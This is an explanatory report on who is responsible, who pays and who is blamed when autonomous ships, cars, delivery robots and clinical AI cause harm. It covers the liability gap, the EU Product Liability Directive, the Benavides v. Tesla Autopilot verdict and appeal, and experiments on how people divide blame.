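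A master can be responsible for a ship at all times without constantly watching it. Masters of ordinary ships sleep while other officers keep watch, and they remain responsible because they give those officers their orders and can refuse to sail. A master on land needs equivalent powers, such as the authority to keep the ship in port when the software or the communications link is unreliable. Without them, the master could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

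The code has been in force since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and adds to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. The voluntary phase will last at least two years, and a mandatory version should take effect on 1 January 2032. An IMO committee was due in December 2026 to restart the working group that will plan how to learn from the code's early use.

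### Approval, data and signatures

The table compares these arrangements with Britain's rules for self-driving cars.

| System | Who can refuse approval | Who holds the operating data | Who is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical software in England | An approved body above Class I; any hospital can decline to install it | The hospital has patients' outcomes, and the manufacturer often has the software's records | A clinical safety officer at each organisation |
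| Exempt decision support in the US | Only the buyer | The same split | Nobody under device law |
| US airliners | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | The airline, and investigators after an accident | The employee who signs a finding for the FAA, and the captain of each flight |
| Autonomous cargo ships | The flag state | The shipping company and its remote centre | The master |
| Self-driving cars in Britain | The transport minister | Mostly the self-driving entity | A nominated person, if regulations require one |

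Hospitals can refuse a product that the regulator has allowed, whereas pedestrians cannot refuse to share a street with a robotaxi. But a hospital needs evidence to use this power well, and that evidence is split between manufacturers and hospitals. The manufacturer may know every rating its tool has given without knowing which patients later had heart attacks. Each hospital knows about its own patients but not about the same mistake in the next city. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's health safety investigator, argues that no single organisation can manage AI's risks alone. Pooling data would be a sensible place to start. Aviation is better at gathering and sharing evidence. Investigators obtained the Lion Air flight data within days, and the faulty sensor reading soon became public, though regulators still left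 the aircraft in service.

Requiring a named person to sign helps only if that person can safely refuse. Authorised Boeing employees already signed under the FAA's system. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A hospital's clinical safety officer is in a similar position, employed by the organisation that wants to install the software. Enforcement is weak, according to NHS England's focus groups, so a hospital that installs the diabetes tool after the officer refuses to approve it may face no consequences until a patient is harmed.

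## Who pays and who is punished after harm

When an autonomous system injures someone, most of the legal consequences come through the civil courts, which decide who must compensate the victim. Criminal courts require much more serious fault, so most such injuries will never lead to a prosecution. In common-law countries, victims mainly sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence. They can sue even if a regulator has approved the product.

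### How the liability gap opens

Suppose a delivery firm's courier rides negligently and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The courier probably cannot afford to pay, but the pedestrian can sue the firm under vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Burton and colleagues explain that this requires a suitable relationship, such as employment, and a wrong closely connected with it. The pedestrian does not have to show that the firm itself did anything wrong.

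The firm then replaces its couriers with pavement robots, and one of them breaks another pedestrian's leg in the same way. A robot is not a legal person, so it has no legal duties and cannot commit a tort. Without a tort, the firm cannot be vicariously liable, so the second pedestrian loses the easiest claim. If every other claim fails too, the pedestrian bears the loss, an outcome known as the liability gap.

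The gap also gives the firm a reason to prefer robots that are more dangerous than its couriers. Suppose the couriers negligently injure ten people a year, each with a claim worth £20,000, so the firm pays £200,000. Robots replacing them would injure 15 people a year, but only three could prove that the firm was at fault. The firm would then pay £60,000, and the other 12 victims would have to try claiming against the manufacturer.

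### The claims that remain

The pedestrian could argue that the firm was careless in choosing, maintaining, updating or monitoring the robot. This argument might succeed if the firm had ignored a series of near misses. But a firm that followed the manufacturer's instructions has usually taken reasonable care, especially if it cannot see how the software makes decisions. The firm is also liable only for kinds of harm it could have foreseen.

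A negligence claim against the manufacturer is expensive because the pedestrian needs experts to show that the design was unsafe and that the manufacturer should have known this when it sold the robot. Meeting official minimum standards generally counts as evidence that the manufacturer took care. A manufacturer may also take a known risk if there is real demand for the product, making it safer would cost too much, and the danger is not far out of proportion to the social benefit.

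Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The pedestrian still has to prove that the robot was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Burton and colleagues think the Act probably does not cover software supplied without a physical medium, such as a faulty online update. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the robot. That defence could defeat many claims about machines that learn in use, or that become unsafe because the streets around them change. Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, though courts have applied it narrowly.

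The gap is smaller when a person still makes the decision. If a doctor carelessly follows bad advice from the AI Clinician sepsis software, the patient can sue the doctor or the hospital. If relying on the software was reasonable, the doctor was not negligent, though a human colleague who gave the same advice might have been. This gives the patient's lawyers a strong reason to turn the doctor into a liability sink.

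Burton and colleagues derive the gap from legal principles and cite no case in which a victim went uncompensated because of it. The gap may be narrower in practice, because English courts can infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it. A judge might infer negligence if a robot drove into a person standing still in daylight, but would find that harder to do for an unusual error that nobody can explain.

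### Four ways to close the gap

Burton and colleagues want tort law to be "tech neutral", meaning that it should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as risky to other people as whatever it replaces. They propose a statutory form of vicarious liability, in which courts would treat the machine as if it were a person only to make its user liable. They reject full legal personhood for machines, which would let them own property and sue.

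Under this rule, the delivery firm would pay £300,000 if its robots injured 15 people in ways that would have been negligent for a courier. If they injured only six, it would pay £120,000. Robots would therefore reduce the firm's liability only if they were safer than couriers.

Deciding when a machine has behaved negligently is difficult. One test is whether a careful human courier would have made the same mistake. A robot that swerves into somebody because of a shadow fails this test. But if a robot's sensors detect a child in the dark whom no courier could have seen, and it still doesn't stop, the firm owes nothing under this test, even though a better robot would have avoided the child. A court could compare the robot with other robots instead, but the victim would then need experts again.

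The table compares this proposal with three alternatives.

| Remedy | Who pays the victim | What the victim must show | Who has a reason to improve safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory vicarious liability | The firm using the system | The machine did something that would be negligent for a person | The firm, which can choose a safer system and use it carefully |
| Strict manufacturer liability | The manufacturer | A defect caused the harm | The manufacturer, but the firm has less reason to maintain and monitor the system well |
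| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which may recover the money from whoever was responsible | The insured machine caused the harm | Both, if premiums and recovery claims reflect their safety records |
| No-fault fund | A public or industry fund | The injury and how it happened | Hardly anyone, unless contributions rise with injuries |

Britain uses compulsory motor insurance to compensate victims of self-driving car accidents. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer may refuse or limit payment to an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. This helps victims because a company with money and experience takes over the technical argument about who was at fault.

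The Act also goes further than tech neutrality, because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car need only prove that the car caused the accident, while one hit by a human driver must prove negligence. Burton and colleagues warn that extra routes to compensation could discourage a technology that reduces risk overall. For cars this effect is probably small, since safer cars should still lead to fewer claims. They also criticise the Act as an ad hoc solution. It works because drivers already had to buy insurance, which English law rarely requires elsewhere, and it does not cover people hurt by other kinds of autonomous system.

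New Zealand's no-fault scheme, the best known, has paid for accidental injuries since the 1970s, whoever was to blame, and generally bars victims from suing for compensation. Under such a scheme, people injured by a machine could be paid without having to explain how it failed. But if nobody sues, the manufacturer may never have to disclose what it knew, so a country with such a scheme needs regulators and investigators who can demand the manufacturer's data.

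### What changes in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that Britain's 1987 Act implemented, and it removes several of the obstacles in that Act.

| Obstacle | Britain's 1987 Act | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is in software supplied online | Probably not covered | Covered, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
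| The defect appears after sale | The manufacturer has a defence | No defence if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control |
| The manufacturer has the evidence | The claimant must still prove the defect | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if the defendant does not comply |
| The system is too complex to explain | The claimant must still prove the defect and its effect | A court can presume either if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely |

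Courts will also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, unless a member state removes it.

If the hospital in Lyon bought the diabetes tool in 2027 and a wrong rating injured a patient, the patient could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its test results for similar patients. If the manufacturer withheld them, it would have to prove that the tool was not defective. This is a considerable change because the patient could otherwise lose for lack of evidence that only the manufacturer has.

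Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, victims there normally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. Products already on the market by the deadline stay under the old rules unless someone later modifies them substantially, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

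The directive deals with manufacturers. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims sue others as well by making it easier to prove that negligence in developing or using an AI system caused harm. In early 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless hospital or delivery firm therefore still depend on national law. Stronger claims against manufacturers do not make a firm pay as much for its robot's errors as for its courier's, which is the imbalance that Burton and colleagues warned about.

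### The crash in Key Largo

Few juries have had to divide fault between a driver and an automated system. One did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

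On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane rural road towards a T-junction. Autopilot limited the car's cruising speed to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. It continued to steer. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

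The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The Tesla went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

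McGee admitted that he had been looking down. He testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and react to stop signs, but he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned it, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his access.

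### The missing data

McGee's car had compressed its crash data into what Tesla calls a snapshot package, which engineers can use to reconstruct what the software detected and commanded. The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023, and Tesla told them it could not find a package from the car. In October 2024 both sides inspected the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole package and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

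The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, either to rule in their favour without a trial or to treat the defect as proved. She refused in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had searched negligently but did not find enough evidence of deliberate concealment, and the plaintiffs had received the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs the delay had caused them.

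Under the new EU directive, by contrast, a court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, even without bad faith. A manufacturer would therefore have much more reason to search properly the first time. The presumption would probably not have decided this case, because the data turned up. But the plaintiffs could recover it only because the wrecked car still existed and they had experts who could read its memory. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises Tesla owners to ask their insurers to keep a crashed car until someone has established what happened.

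### How the award reached $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. Tesla owes only its own share of this:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to $242.6 million. McGee had settled separately with the victims. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

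The plaintiffs said the design was defective because it lacked a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had not warned drivers adequately.

Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee alone caused it by speeding with his eyes off the road. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms and rear-end collisions. Uber's engineers worried about the same trade-off.

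This defence is strongest on braking and weaker on where drivers could use Autopilot. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car could evidently detect other roads, because it lowered its cruising speed on them, so Tesla could probably have switched the feature off there.

It is less clear whether that would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' case therefore depended on showing that complacency made McGee take his eyes off the road. The experiments on automation make this plausible, but they cannot establish what one driver would have done. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, which allowed it to accept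 that both he and the design contributed.

### The appeal

Tesla also wants a new trial because the jury heard about the missing data, Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, and other Autopilot crashes. The complaint about the data has some merit, since the judge had already found no deliberate cover-up. But in February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

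The punitive award is the largest sum in dispute. Tesla says Florida allows such damages against a manufacturer only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a Florida appeal court rejected them on very similar evidence in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. If some punitive damages survive, Tesla argues that state law caps them at three times its own share of the compensation, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that share. If the state cap were instead based on the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. The table shows what Tesla would owe, in millions of dollars.

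| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| The same limit, with compensation cut as Tesla asks | About 23 | About 23 | About 46 |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists Tesla's appeal as pending in the federal Eleventh Circuit. If the court accepts Tesla's main argument, the company will owe nothing. The Florida, Alabama and Georgia attorneys general filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

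Tesla and its supporters say that large awards will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. This concern is reasonable if juries punish companies for features they have not yet invented. However, Tesla already had records of one driver's 23 lapses and could have acted on them without inventing anything. Liability for ignoring such records would encourage manufacturers to use them, although it could also lead some to collect less data.

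### Who is prosecuted

Prosecutors have mostly charged the person in the driving seat. After the Tempe crash, the local county attorney's office passed the question of Uber's liability to neighbouring Yavapai County because it had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, without explaining why in detail. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety management eight months later. In 2020 a grand jury charged the supervisor with negligent homicide. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, a less serious offence.

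Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla was on Autopilot in December 2019 when it left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt.

| Crash | Person in the driving seat | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Guilty plea to endangerment, three years' supervised probation | No charge; Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family |
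| Gardena, 2019 | No-contest plea to vehicular manslaughter, two years' probation | No charge |
| Key Largo, 2019 | 67% of civil fault, private settlement | 33% of civil fault and punitive damages, under appeal |

Both prosecuted drivers had a duty to watch the road, so charging them was defensible, and neither went to prison. But no criminal court examined the companies' conduct. It is fairly easy to prove that a driver was not watching the road, whereas a case against a company faces the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many people. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 is better suited to such cases. It makes an organisation guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior managers played a substantial part in that breach. Under such a law, a prosecutor could have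 used Uber's missing safety plan and unwatched videos as evidence of a gross breach, though "gross" is a demanding standard.

In the Key Largo case, punitive damages punished a company that no prosecutor had charged. Such damages depend on victims who can afford a long lawsuit and refuse to settle. Uber settled privately over Elaine Herzberg's death, so no jury decided how much of the fault belonged to the company.

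### How people divide blame in experiments

If moral crumple zones are common, people should tend to blame a human for failures that were largely the machine's. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested something close to this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the human more.

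This gives the idea some support, particularly for cars in which a person is supposed to correct the software. But the human in those stories had made a mistake and could have prevented the death, whereas Elish's concept is about people who had little real control. Other experiments have found the opposite bias. Peng Liu and Yong Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that people tended to blame the automation and its makers more than the human user.

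Doctors' liability seems to depend on whether they agreed with the software. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the approximate share who sided with the patient.

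| What the software did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The share of jurors siding with the patient was 23 percentage points higher for the brain bleed, and 15 points higher for the cancer, when the AI had found the problem than when the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI's warnings were wrong reduced this effect. For the brain bleed, the share fell from 73% to about 49%.

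The situation closest to a moral crumple zone is the one in which the software also missed the problem. Jurors were no harsher then than when the radiologist had worked alone. Yet about half still found against the radiologist in the brain bleed case, so the software's error gave the radiologist little protection. The experiment tested only the radiologist's liability, so it cannot show how jurors would have divided the blame between the radiologist and the software's developer.

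Kevin Tobia and colleagues found a similar pattern with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants judged a doctor less harshly for following the AI's advice when it recommended standard treatment. When the AI recommended something unusual, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no comparable protection. The two medical experiments suggest that a doctor who overrules software takes a legal risk, even with good reasons. That could push doctors towards accepting the software's advice, although hospitals want reviewers who will question it.

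A direct test of Elish's idea would vary how much control the person had, and none of these experiments did. Researchers could describe the same crash to participants but vary whether the driver had one, five or 20 seconds to respond. If participants blamed the driver with one second about as much as the driver with 20, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.
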